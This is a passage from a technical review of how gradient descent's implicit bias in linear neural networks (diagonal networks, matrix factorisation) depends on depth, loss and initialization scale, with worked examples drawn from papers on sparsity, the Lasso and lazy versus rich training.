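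A change of architecture changes the norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that for a broad class of linear models with an exponential loss, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of one fixed problem, which is to minimise the sum of squared weights while giving every example a margin of at least 1. To translate this into a statement about the linear predictor β that the network computes, one asks how small the sum of squared weights can be for a given β:

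- For a fully connected network of depth N, it is N‖β‖^(2/N), where ‖β‖ is the ordinary length of β. Depth changes the formula, but not which β is smallest.
- For a diagonal network, it is N Σ_i |β_i|^(2/N). At depth 2 this is twice the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, and greater depth favours sparse predictors more strongly.
- For a convolutional network whose filters are as long as the input, it is the same sum taken over the Fourier coefficients of β. Convolution multiplies each frequency separately, so in these coordinates the network is diagonal. It favours predictors that use few frequencies.

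A dataset with one example, with input (2, 1) and label 1, distinguishes the first two. The predictor must satisfy 2β_1 + β_2 ≥ 1. The vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm that does so is (0.4, 0.2), while the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0). A fully connected network's predictor therefore ends up pointing along (2, 1), while that of a diagonal network of depth 2 ends up pointing along (1, 0) and ignores the second input.

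These theorems are somewhat weaker than Ji and Telgarsky's. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions, whereas Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence for fully connected networks. For diagonal and convolutional networks of depth 3 or more, minimising the sum is not a convex problem, and training is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, which may not be the minimum.

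### Why the norm works in one setting and not in the other

In 2019, Arora, Hu and colleagues suggested that the number of outputs explains the difference. A product matrix with a single output is a row vector and has only one mode, so there is no competition between modes for depth to amplify. This fits Vardi's report that, with the squared loss, two-layer fully connected networks with one output and tiny initial weights reach the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, as a single-layer model does.

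But the number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because in classification a norm seems to describe the bias of networks with several outputs too. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues inferred from earlier results on matrix sensing that a two-layer network in this setting maximises the margin measured by the nuclear norm. They suspected that deeper networks favour sparse singular values more strongly, but did not prove it.

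The bias also depends on the loss. With a loss such as the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound on separable data, so the influence of the starting point fades and the sum of squared weights determines the direction in which they grow. With the squared loss, the errors usually vanish while the weights are still finite, and training stops at the first weights that fit the data. These need not have the smallest sum of squares, as the example with the two observed diagonal entries showed.

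With several modes and a squared loss, a norm can still describe the end point if the modes do not turn. Each mode's strength then follows its own equation, and the end point depends only on the total effect of each measurement, not on the order in which the errors acted. The proof for commuting measurements relies on this property, which also holds for the diagonal networks of the next section. In both counterexamples, the modes turn. In the 4-by-4 problem, the leading direction turns from nearly equal weights toward (1, 100, 1, 100). In Razin and Cohen's problem, if training starts at a multiple of the identity, the leading direction turns from (1, 1) toward (1, 0).

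### Rank as a replacement

Razin and Cohen proposed that minimising rank may be a more useful description than minimising a norm. Minimising rank accounts for both counterexamples and for the experiments with few visible entries. In their own problem, however, every exact solution has rank 2, and training lowers only the effective rank. Gradient flow also may not find the lowest rank, because at best it follows the greedy procedure of the previous section.

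In the example with the two observed diagonal entries, a matrix of rank 1 fits, but training from a multiple of the identity ends at the identity matrix, which has the highest possible effective rank. Other starts generally don't reach rank 1 either. In a symmetric product UUᵀ, each observed diagonal entry is the squared length of one row of U, so gradient flow changes the lengths of the rows but not their directions. The hidden entry therefore ends at the cosine of the angle between the two initial rows, however small the initialization, and the result has rank 1 only if the rows started parallel. This problem is exceptional because no observed entry connects the two rows. It also falls outside the theorem of Li, Luo and Lyu, which requires a unique leading direction at the origin.

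Minimising rank also doesn't always determine a single solution. In the 4-by-4 problem, every column of the form (c, 100c, 1/c, 100/c) gives a rank-1 matrix that fits the data. Gradient flow on a single column conserves v_1² + v_2² − v_3² − v_4², so this difference stays near zero if training starts near zero. Among these columns, it is exactly zero only when c = ±1. Both values give the same matrix, which has the smallest nuclear norm of all the rank-1 solutions, so in this case training favours low rank first and a small norm second.

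Vardi concluded in 2022 that nobody knew an explicit function that training minimises in matrix factorisation, and that the bias is best seen as a heuristic for lowering rank. The evidence for low rank in general underdetermined problems is still partly empirical. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) argues from simpler cases that low rank should be expected, and supports this with simulations on 20-by-20 matrices of rank 2. It also offers a geometric alternative to both norm and rank. On this view, the flow favours solutions where volume is largest, as measured by the metric in which balanced flow is steepest descent.

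## When does the same mechanism give sparse solutions?

In the last section, a norm predicted the end point of training whenever the modes could not turn. In a diagonal linear network they cannot turn, because all the weight matrices are diagonal. Each input x_i passes through its own chain of scalar weights, and the network outputs the sum Σ β_i x_i, where β_i is the product of the weights in chain i. The coordinate axes replace the singular directions, and the sizes of the coefficients replace the mode strengths. A preference for a few strong modes therefore becomes a preference for sparse solutions, which have only a few large coefficients.

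### Coefficients that grow in proportion to their size

With two layers, β_i = a_i b_i. This product equals ((a_i + b_i)/2)² − ((a_i − b_i)/2)², so gradient flow moves it in the same way, apart from the unit of time, as it moves

β_i = u_i² − v_i².

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) uses this second form and starts all the u_i and v_i at the same value α. The network then computes zero at the start but is not at a saddle point, and each coefficient can grow in either direction. If v_i starts at zero instead, it stays there, and β_i can never become negative.

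Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. Gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = −2g_i u_i,  dv_i/dt = 2g_i v_i.

Write G_i for the pull on β_i added up over training, that is, the integral of −g_i. The solution is u_i = α e^(2G_i) and v_i = α e^(−2G_i), so

β_i = 2α² sinh(4G_i),  dβ_i/dt = −4g_i √(β_i² + 4α⁴).

A coefficient much larger than α² grows at a rate proportional to its size, as mode strengths do at depth 2. A coefficient much smaller than α² moves at about 8α² times the pull, so its speed depends only on the pull, as in a single-layer model.

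If the only data point has input (1, 2) and target 2, a perfect fit needs β_1 + 2β_2 = 2. Up to a factor of 2, this is the single-measurement problem from the section on low rank. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). The pull on β_2 is always twice the pull on β_1. If both coefficients are nonnegative and start at 0.0001, the depth-2 formula for the single-measurement problem gives β_2 = 10,000β_1². Training then ends at β_1 = 0.00998, about 100 times its starting value, and β_2 = 0.995, almost 10,000 times its starting value.

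### Mirror flow and its potential

Solving the formula for β_i for the accumulated pull and differentiating gives

d/dt arcsinh(β_i/(2α²)) = −4g_i.

In ordinary gradient flow, β_i moves at a speed proportional to the pull. Here, a nonlinear function of β_i moves at that speed instead. This is called mirror flow, and it is gradient flow in a geometry where the same change in β_i counts as a longer step near zero than far from it.

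The distorted copy is the derivative of a convex function, the potential

Q_α(β) = Σ_i α² q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution with the smallest Q_α. The gradient of the loss is always a combination of the training inputs, so the gradient of Q_α at the end point is also a combination of them. Any other solution differs from the end point by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs. Moving toward that solution leaves Q_α unchanged to first order, and because Q_α is strictly convex, it must be larger there. This is the same argument as the one from Pythagoras' theorem, with Q_α in place of the sum of squares.

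A second proof, in *Compressive Sensing*, applies to nonnegative coefficients at any depth. The proof uses the Bregman divergence as the distance from the current β to a solution z. This is how far the potential at z lies above its tangent plane at β. For every solution, the distance shrinks at the same rate, which is a fixed multiple of the current loss. The solutions therefore stay in the same order of distance, and training ends at the one that was nearest at the start.

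The shape of q explains the role of α. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so for large α the potential is nearly proportional to the sum of squares. For large |z|, q(z) is about |z|(ln|z| − 1). If α is tiny, the factor ln(1/α²) dominates, and Q_α divided by it approaches Σ|β_i|, the ℓ1 norm. In the example, the end points are as follows:

| α | β_1 | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
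| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |

Woodworth and colleagues showed that training does not generally end at the fitting weights nearest to where it started, although assuming that it does gives the right limits for very small and very large α. With α = 0.01, the nearest weights that fit the example give β_1 ≈ 0.00035, almost thirty times smaller than the value that gradient flow reaches.

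### How small the start must be

At depth 2, the potential approaches the ℓ1 norm only logarithmically as the initialization shrinks. For nonnegative coefficients, *Compressive Sensing* gives an explicit bound on how far the ℓ1 norm of the end point can exceed the minimum. With 100 coefficients, a minimum ℓ1 norm of 1, and every coefficient starting at 0.000001, the bound is 50% at depth 2 and 5.7% at depth 3. To guarantee an excess of at most 1%, each weight must start at about 10^(−101) at depth 2, but 0.0018 is small enough at depth 3.

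These guarantees may require a much smaller α than a particular problem needs. Still, Woodworth and colleagues proved that at depth 2, the potential is close to a multiple of the ℓ1 norm for all vectors at once only if α is exponentially small. At depth 3 or more, a polynomially small α suffices. They suggest that this may explain why depth helped in the matrix completion experiments of Arora, Hu and colleagues.

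Woodworth and colleagues obtained the same limit, the ℓ1 norm, at every depth from 2 upward when all weights start at the same size. In classification, however, deeper diagonal networks favour sparsity more strongly.

### A small ℓ1 norm does not always mean few coefficients

The ℓ1 norm is a convex substitute for the number of nonzero coefficients, as the nuclear norm is for rank, but the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is not always the sparsest. Suppose two data points have inputs (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), both with target 1. The predictor (10, 0, 0) fits both points with one nonzero coefficient and has ℓ1 norm 10, while (0, 1, 1) fits them with two and has norm 2. When the coefficients are nonnegative and all start at 0.0001, gradient flow ends near (0.0006, 1, 1) instead of the sparsest solution. Starting from smaller positive values brings the result closer to (0, 1, 1).

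*Compressive Sensing* restates the exact condition under which the two criteria agree, called the null space property. It concerns every nonzero change to the coefficients that leaves all predictions on the training data the same. For each such change and every choice of s coefficients, the absolute changes in those s must add up to less than the absolute changes in the rest. The property holds if and only if every vector with at most s nonzero coefficients is the unique ℓ1 minimiser for the data it generates.

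The example with β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 violates the condition even for s = 1, because adding (2, −1) to β leaves the prediction the same and the first entry of this change is larger in magnitude than the second. Training from a tiny start returns (0, 1) whether the true predictor is (0, 1) or (2, 0), which is just as sparse. Random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability once there are enough of them, so diagonal networks recover sparse vectors well in many standard tests.

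### One coefficient at a time

The potential describes only the end point. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the whole path at depth 2 for vanishing α. To see how it arises, define a score for each coefficient, s_i = 2G_i/ln(1/α). For small α, the formula for β_i then says that

|β_i| ≈ α^(2 − 2|s_i|).

A coefficient whose score lies strictly between −1 and 1 is practically zero. If the score went beyond 1 or −1 by a fixed amount, the coefficient would be enormous. Any coefficient of ordinary size must therefore have a score of almost exactly 1 if it is positive, or −1 if it is negative. If we measure time in units of ½ ln(1/α), each score changes at the rate −g_i. In the limit, the path follows this algorithm:

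1. Start with all coefficients and all scores at zero.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed. The gradient is then constant, so the scores move along straight lines. Wait until another score is about to leave the range from −1 to 1.
3. Jump to the coefficients that minimise the loss under sign constraints. Coefficients with score 1 must be at least zero, those with score −1 must be at most zero, and all others must equal zero.
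4. Stop if the gradient is zero. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the example with β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, the pulls at zero are 2 and 4. The score of β_2 reaches 1 at time 0.25, when the score of β_1 is 0.5. The coefficients jump to (0, 1), which fits the data, and training stops. Because its score is 0.5, β_1 ends at a size of about α, which matches the last rows of the table.

Each stopping point before the last is a saddle point of the loss as a function of the weights. Pesme and Flammarion proved that the loss falls at every jump, that the number of jumps is finite, and that the last jump ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. They assume only that the columns of the data matrix are in general position, which is true with probability 1 for inputs from a continuous distribution.

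The path is simplest when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated with equal variance, the true predictor β* is sparse, and its nonzero coefficients differ enough in size. Training then switches on the true coefficients from largest to smallest, and none of them switches off again. Coefficient i switches on at about time 1/|β*_i|. This is the staircase of separate modes from the section on plateaus.

Correlated inputs allow a coefficient to switch off and even to return with the opposite sign. Pesme and Flammarion illustrate this with two data points and two inputs, whose matrix XᵀX has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and a true predictor (−0.2, 2). (The paper prints the last entry of the matrix as −0.2, but a diagonal entry of XᵀX cannot be negative, and 0.1 gives the saddles that the paper lists.) With a loss averaged over the data points, the algorithm gives this path:

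| Time | β_1 | β_2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 10 to 13.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.006 |
| after 46.7 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The true value of β_1 is negative, but β_1 first becomes positive because input 1 is correlated with input 2 and can partly substitute for it. When the score of β_2 reaches 1, the score of β_1 is also 1. The coefficients then jump to (0, 1.6), the best fit with both nonnegative. They cannot jump straight to (−0.2, 2), because a negative β_1 needs a score of −1 and scores change continuously. The score of β_1 takes another 33.3 units of time to fall from 1 to −1.

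The scores also distinguish this path from a greedy search, which would switch on the coefficient with the largest current pull. Suppose one inactive coefficient has a score of 0.9 and a pull of 0.1, while another has a score of 0 and a pull of 0.2. If the pulls stay the same, the first coefficient switches on after 1 unit of time, while the second would need 5. The first has the weaker pull, but it has already grown during earlier stages. Pesme and Flammarion point out that repeatedly following the direction of steepest downward curvature would amount to orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that does not always find the smallest ℓ1 norm.

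After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that compressed sensing researchers had published the algorithm a decade earlier as the adaptive inverse scale space method, with no connection to neural networks. Berthier's *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022) had also described the path of a diagonal network as a series of jumps, but only in a setting where coefficients can become nonzero but never return to zero.

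Pesme and Flammarion added a proof that gradient flow converges to this path, uniformly over any time interval that avoids the jumps. The proof gives no rate of convergence. In their experiments, the agreement at a given α deteriorated quickly after each saddle.

### The connection to the Lasso

The Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, minimises the loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm. Its solutions for all values of λ form the Lasso path. For λ = 1/t, a Lasso solution β satisfies the same sign rules as the algorithm, with −t∇ℓ(β) in place of the scores. In the network, the scores are the integral of −∇ℓ over the path up to time t. The Lasso's conditions depend only on the current β, so its path is continuous, while the network's path has jumps.

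The gradient of a squared loss is linear in β, so the integral of the gradient up to time t equals t times the gradient at the average of the path. This suggests comparing the Lasso solution with the average of the coefficients up to time t, rather than with their current values. Berthier (2025) proved in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* that, for vanishing initial weights, this average minimises the Lasso objective with λ = 1/t, provided that every coefficient of t times the Lasso solution changes monotonically with t.

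The two-input example violates this condition. At time 20, the network is at (0, 1.6), its average is (0.033, 0.533), and the Lasso solution is (0, 0.6). The average's first coordinate is still positive because β_1 was positive earlier, but that coordinate is already zero in the Lasso solution. Berthier proved only an approximate version for such cases, with an error bound that grows with the departure from monotonicity.

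Berthier also generated 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three data points, and 76% of them met the condition. In the examples he plotted, the average path stayed within 4% of the optimal Lasso objective, and was about ten times closer when the condition held. Problems this small are weak evidence of how often the condition holds in high dimensions. The theorem makes precise the common observation that training time acts like the inverse of a penalty. A network stopped early is like a Lasso with a large λ, though the exact correspondence requires averaging over the path.

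### Deeper networks and other ways to build a coefficient

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the algorithm to two kinds of network. The first kind is a diagonal network of depth 3 or more whose initial weights shrink to zero in fixed but almost arbitrary proportions. The second is a two-layer network in a broad sense, where each coefficient is an analytic function k_i of its own small group of weights. Each k_i must equal zero at the origin, have its only critical point there, and not level off as the weights grow. At the origin, it must curve upward most strongly in one unique direction and downward most strongly in another.

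In both cases, each coefficient i has its own score thresholds, t_i⁺ for becoming positive and t_i⁻ for becoming negative, which replace 1 and −1. Training then ends at the solution that minimises a modified ℓ1 norm, which weights positive values of coefficient i by t_i⁺ and negative values by t_i⁻.

The thresholds measure how far the initial weights are from escaping the neighbourhood of zero. The time a coefficient takes to escape is this distance divided by its pull. At depth 3, suppose the weights in one chain start in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.5. Their product is positive, so the chain starts closer to escaping in the positive direction. The formula of Zhao and colleagues gives a threshold of 1.21 for a positive coefficient and exactly twice that, 2.42, for a negative one. For an ordinary product of two weights, both thresholds are 1 whatever the proportions.

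The modified norm still favours sparse solutions, but it can change which inputs the network uses. In an example with two data points and four inputs, the predictor with the smallest ℓ1 norm uses inputs 3 and 4. If the first coefficient counts half as much in the norm, the optimal predictor uses inputs 1 and 4 instead. At depth 3 or more, the relative sizes of the initial weights therefore affect which inputs the network uses, even in the limit of tiny initial weights.

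The theorem also requires that the data allow a perfect fit, that no two coefficients be due to switch on at the same time, and that each chain in a deep network have a unique smallest initial weight. It shows that the path passes arbitrarily close to every point of the algorithm in the limit, but gives no guarantee for any given initial scale. To check it numerically, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-input network from weights of size 10^(−60) in high-precision arithmetic, and the coefficients closely matched the three predicted stages. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves a similar description of the end point for gradient descent with finite steps or random batches, with a correction that vanishes as the steps shrink.

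### What fixed directions leave out

The sparsity depends on the diagonal structure as well as on multiplying weights together. Starting from tiny weights, a fully connected network with two layers and one output reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as the last section showed. In the example β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, its only mode turns toward the data point (1, 2), and training ends at (0.4, 0.8). In the diagonal network, β_1 and β_2 belong to separate chains, and the chain with the stronger pull fits the data before the other grows much.

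A fully connected network with several outputs again has competing modes, but their directions also rotate during training, so the order in which the errors occur matters. The derivation of the potential no longer works, because it requires each coefficient to depend only on its own accumulated pull. The scores don't apply either, because they are defined for fixed coordinates.

When the sparsest or lowest-rank solution does not have the smallest norm, the two kinds of network can behave in opposite ways. In the 4-by-4 completion problem of the last section, training led to the lower rank rather than the smaller nuclear norm. In the three-input problem above, it led to the smaller ℓ1 norm rather than the sparser predictor. We therefore cannot extend the result for diagonal networks to matrices by replacing coefficients with singular values. Berthier hopes that following the path over time,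 as in his proof, will eventually explain how far matrix factorisation departs from the smallest nuclear norm.

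## How do the initial weights decide whether the bias appears?

Most of the results so far assume that training starts from weights near zero. A network that starts elsewhere can fit the same data without any preference for low rank or sparsity. Two scalar weights trained to have a product of 1 can show both behaviours. If they start at 0.01 and 0.01, each grows a hundredfold. If they start at 10 and 0, their product again starts near zero, but training ends at about 10.0005 and 0.1, so the weights have barely moved relative to their overall size.

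In both cases the product f = ab changes at rate (a² + b²)(s − f). From the small start, a² + b² grows from 0.0002 to 2, which causes the plateau and the sudden rise. From the large start, it stays close to 100, so f approaches the target exponentially, as a single weight would with a larger step size. Researchers call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. In larger networks, the neural tangent kernel takes the place of a² + b². It measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another, and training is lazy if the kernel stays almost constant.

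Gradient flow conserves λ = a² − b², so a² + b² equals √(λ² + 4f²). The product therefore moves like a single weight while it is well below |λ|/2, and grows in proportion to its size once it is well above. The matrix version of such a start is W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = λI. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer networks exactly for these starts, assuming whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. If the weights also start aligned with the modes, each strength u follows du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(s − u). For the three modes of the earlier example, starting at 0.001, this gives the following times to half strength:

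| λ | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

At λ = 10 training is fast, but all the modes are learned together, so W no longer passes near matrices of low rank. λ also changes where training ends when the data don't fully determine W. One example is the problem where the top-left entry of W plus half the bottom-right entry must equal 1, with W_1 starting at zero and W_2 at √λ times the identity. With λ = 0.01, training ends with 0.975 and 0.049 on the diagonal of W, so W is close to rank 1. With λ = 10, it ends with 0.80 and 0.40, like a single-layer model.

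### Lazy and rich modes in one network

Random weights can have the same effect even when the layers' weights are the same size. Suppose a two-layer network has h hidden units, many more than it has inputs or outputs, and all its weights start with variance v. For each mode, the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights each have a squared length of about hv. They are almost perpendicular, so the strength u of the mode starts near zero. If we ignore small overlaps between modes, u grows at 2√(u² + (hv)²) times its pull.

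The number hv is therefore the threshold below which modes are lazy and above which they are rich. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (Tu, Aranguri and Jacot, 2024) derives a formula for the product matrix that covers both regimes and the mixed one in between. At the start every mode is lazy, which lets the network align with the task from any random start. Modes that cross the threshold then converge quickly, and the network keeps a bias toward low rank, which purely lazy training lacks.

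In the depth-2 matrix completion runs of Arora, Hu and colleagues, the threshold was 0.0001, far below the strength of any important mode. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have raised it to 1.

### Width changes what counts as small

Since the threshold is hv, widening a network while keeping its weights the same size makes it lazier. Jacot and colleagues therefore set the variance to v = h^(−γ) in every layer and let the width grow. At depth 2 the threshold becomes h^(1−γ), which grows with width if γ is below 1 and shrinks if γ is above 1.

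They proved a geometric version of this change for any depth N. A short estimate gives its exponents. A random factor of width h multiplies the length of a typical vector by about g = √(hv) = h^((1−γ)/2). A change in W_1 passes through N − 1 further factors, so if g is large, a change of size g^(−(N−1)) is enough to fit the data. The first and last factors have size about g, and setting both to zero reaches a saddle because every gradient then vanishes.

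For γ < 1, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. For γ > 1, it starts close to a saddle, while its distance to the nearest minimum stays roughly constant as width grows. At γ = 1, both distances stay roughly constant. In a depth-4 network with γ = 0.75, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 brings the nearest minimum 5.6 times closer and puts the nearest saddle 1.8 times further away. With γ = 2, the same increase brings the nearest saddle ten times closer.

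Jacot and colleagues tested the consequences on a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 with 20% of its entries visible. For γ < 1, the networks learned matrices of almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as, or worse than, predicting zero everywhere. Lazy training should have this effect because it leaves the hidden entries at their random initial values. For larger γ, the test error approached zero, and the transition became sharper as the networks grew wider.

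The low-rank solutions take longer to reach. In the lazy regime the loss falls exponentially, but for γ > 1 the plateaus lengthen with width, so training never finishes in the infinite-width limit. At γ = 1 the plateaus stay about the same length as width grows, and the constant in the variance can matter a lot. The first-escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not cover the infinite-width limit, because it applies to a fixed width as the initial weights shrink to zero.

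### How small is small enough at each depth?

Even outside the lazy regime, a balanced network learns modes one at a time only if its initialization is small. The initialization must be far smaller at depth 2 than at greater depths (see the section on plateaus). The bounds in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* depend on the ratio r > 1 between the strengths of two modes. At depth 2, the largest initialization that makes the network learn them separately is exponentially small in 1/(r − 1). At depth N ≥ 3, it is at least a constant times (r − 1)^(N/(N−2)) for r close to 1. The exponent is 3 at depth 3 and 2 at depth 4, and approaches 1 as depth grows.

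These bounds are loose, but the equation for separate modes gives the actual thresholds. The table lists the largest initial weights for which the stronger mode reaches 80% of its final strength before the weaker one reaches 10%, with the initial product in brackets:

| Depth | Strengths 2 and 1 | Strengths 1.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 (0.0015) | 0.000000003 (10^(−17)) |
| 3 | 0.26 (0.017) | 0.052 (0.00014) |
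| 4 | 0.40 (0.027) | 0.17 (0.00085) |

Initial weights of 0.05 are common in practice, but weights of 10^(−9) are not. At common sizes, a third layer is helpful but not necessary for separating the stages when the modes differ by a factor of 2. If they differ by only 10%, the stages separate only with the third layer.

This comparison assumes that every mode has its own equation. Li and colleagues extended the conclusion to general losses on a product of matrices. They proved that deep gradient flow starting from a vanishingly small multiple of the identity follows a deep version of greedy low-rank learning, at least early in training. The agreement depends much less on the initial scale than it does at depth 2, so the bias is easier to see at practical scales.

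### When one layer starts larger than the other

The large start at the beginning of this section had one large weight and one small one. With scalars it makes no difference which is which, but with several inputs it does. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a network with one hidden unit, whose input weights form a vector w and whose output weight is a number a. The predictor is β = aw, and with gradient g it obeys

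dβ/dt = −(a² I + wwᵀ) g.

Kunin and colleagues call the initial weights upstream if λ = a² − ‖w‖² is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster. The large output weight a magnifies the gradient for w, so w can turn quickly with little effect on the kernel. If λ is large, β follows the path of a single-layer model, so training is lazy.

In a downstream start, λ is negative and w is the large part. The matrix in the equation is then almost |λ| times the projection onto the current direction of β, so the predictor changes length quickly but turns very slowly. Suppose λ = −100 and the target has length 1. The length settles within a few hundredths of a unit of time to the best fit available in the initial direction. The cosine of the angle between the predictor and the target then takes about 300 units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime,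 because the kernel stays fixed at first and changes only while the predictor turns.

Imbalance can also change which solution training reaches. The single data point from earlier requires β_1 + 2β_2 = 2. If the predictor starts near zero, upstream and balanced starts both lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.4, 0.8). A strongly downstream start whose predictor points along (1, 0) ends near (2, 0), because rescaling the predictor along that direction is enough to fit the data. So with one hidden unit, lazy and rich training can reach the same solution, while a downstream start keeps whatever direction it began with.

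With several outputs, the shape of the network determines which sign of λ causes the delay. A network that narrows from input to output is lazy for large positive λ and has a delayed rich phase for large negative λ. In a network that widens, the signs are reversed. The delay arises when the directions fixed at the start by the large layer do not include those required for the task. If the input and output have equal width, a large λ of either sign leads to lazy training. In linear networks of every shape, only initializations near λ = 0 produce rich learning without a delay.

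The weights can still reflect the task's structure after lazy training. Dominé and colleagues found that, for large |λ|, the large layer ends close to a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, while the small layer reflects the structure of the task. With λ = 100 and modes of strength 4 and 1, the squared singular values of the second layer end at 100.16 and 100.01, and those of the first at 0.16 and 0.01. The modes differ clearly in the first layer, but that layer is too small to affect the kernel.

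### Where common initialisations fall

Practical schemes set the variance of a layer's initial weights according to its width. LeCun's scheme uses 1 divided by the number of incoming units, He's uses twice that, and Glorot's uses 2 divided by the sum of incoming and outgoing units. Between hidden layers of equal width h, all three give a variance proportional to 1/h, which is the borderline case γ = 1.

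The first layer is different because its variance under the LeCun and He schemes depends on the number of inputs and doesn't shrink as the hidden layer widens. In a two-layer linear network with LeCun weights, 784 inputs, few outputs and 1,000 hidden units, the squared lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors are about 1.28 and 1. If we ignore overlaps between modes, the threshold is half their sum, or about 1.1. With 100,000 hidden units, the threshold would be about 64. This ordinary initialization is therefore near the border of the lazy regime with 1,000 hidden units, and moves into that regime as the hidden layer widens.

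Dominé and colleagues also calculated the average value of λ under these schemes. For layers with 160, 80 and 120 units, it is 0.5 for LeCun weights, 1 for He weights and −0.13 for Glorot weights. As all widths grow in proportion, each entry of W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ converges to the corresponding entry of λI, and they argue from this that wide networks come very close to the starts their solutions assume. But the number of entries also grows, so the matrix as a whole need not approach λI. In this example, the eigenvalues of W_1W_1ᵀ under LeCun weights spread from about 0.09 to 2.9 instead of gathering at 1, and larger widths in the same proportions would not narrow the spread. The exact solutions therefore apply only approximately to random starts.

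In 2026, Yarotsky and colleagues studied generic Gaussian initial weights directly. In the matrix case, they fitted the p-by-p identity with a product of hidden width h and expanded the average loss in powers of time. Different terms dominate depending on how h and the weight variance v scale with p. When the weights are very large, the network's output is much larger than the target, and most of training only shrinks it. Other scalings give lazy training or one of several rich limits. All these regimes meet when h and 1/v both grow in proportion to p, which is again the scaling of the common initialization schemes.

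They also find no lazy limit for symmetric products UUᵀ, whose average loss they solved completely in the large-size limit. The scalar case suggests why. If a = b, the speed factor is 2a², which is large only if the product a² is also large. A lazy start needs large weights whose contributions to the output cancel, but here the contributions are squares, which cannot cancel because they are never negative.

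Experiments on practical nonlinear networks suggest that rescaling the standard initial weights can strengthen or weaken the bias. Kunin and colleagues divided the first layer's initial weights by a factor and, in networks without normalisation, multiplied the last layer's by the same factor to keep the initial function unchanged. Smaller first-layer weights made the filters of image networks more like edge detectors and reduced the data needed to learn a synthetic hierarchical task. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, shrinking only the embedding, which holds less than 6% of the parameters, substantially shortened the delay between memorising the training data and generalising. Larger first-layer weights could have the opposite effect.

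Such upstream starts would be lazy in linear networks. Kunin and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLU units responding only to inputs on one side of a boundary. When a unit's input weights change direction quickly, that boundary moves and the kernel changes, even though the weights have moved little.

### What one step of training already changes

In a rich start, feature learning begins with the first gradient step. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of that step in infinitely wide networks with the mean-field scaling, which corresponds to γ = 1. The step adds a rank-one matrix, aligned with the targets, to each layer's table of inner products between its responses to pairs of inputs. In layer ℓ, the strength of this matrix is proportional to the square of the step size and to ℓ(ℓ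 + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. This last factor is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so deeper layers learn the task faster.

The new features do not always help. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights, to the features before and after the step. The step multiplied all predictions by one constant of at least 1, which undoes part of the penalty's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that all directions have equal variance, as most exact solutions assume, then no step size or penalty makes ridge regression on the new features better than the best ridge regression on the original ones.

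An advantage appears if the inputs vary more in one direction and the target depends strongly enough on that direction. With one example per five input dimensions and an extra variance of 10 in that direction, the theorem guarantees an advantage for signal-to-noise ratios between about 0.13 and 0.48. This ratio is the squared alignment of the target with the direction, divided by the noise variance.

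### Starts inherited from an earlier task

Initial weights can come from earlier training. Suppose two scalar weights have learned the target 1 and both equal 1, and the target then changes to −1. Both weights shrink at the same rate and approach the saddle at the origin, where training stalls. If λ is not zero, the product instead passes through zero at speed |λ| and continues to −1. Dominé and colleagues proved the corresponding result for matrices. In their simulations of fine-tuning, where a trained network continues training on a new task, performance also improved when they rescaled the pretrained layers to a larger λ.

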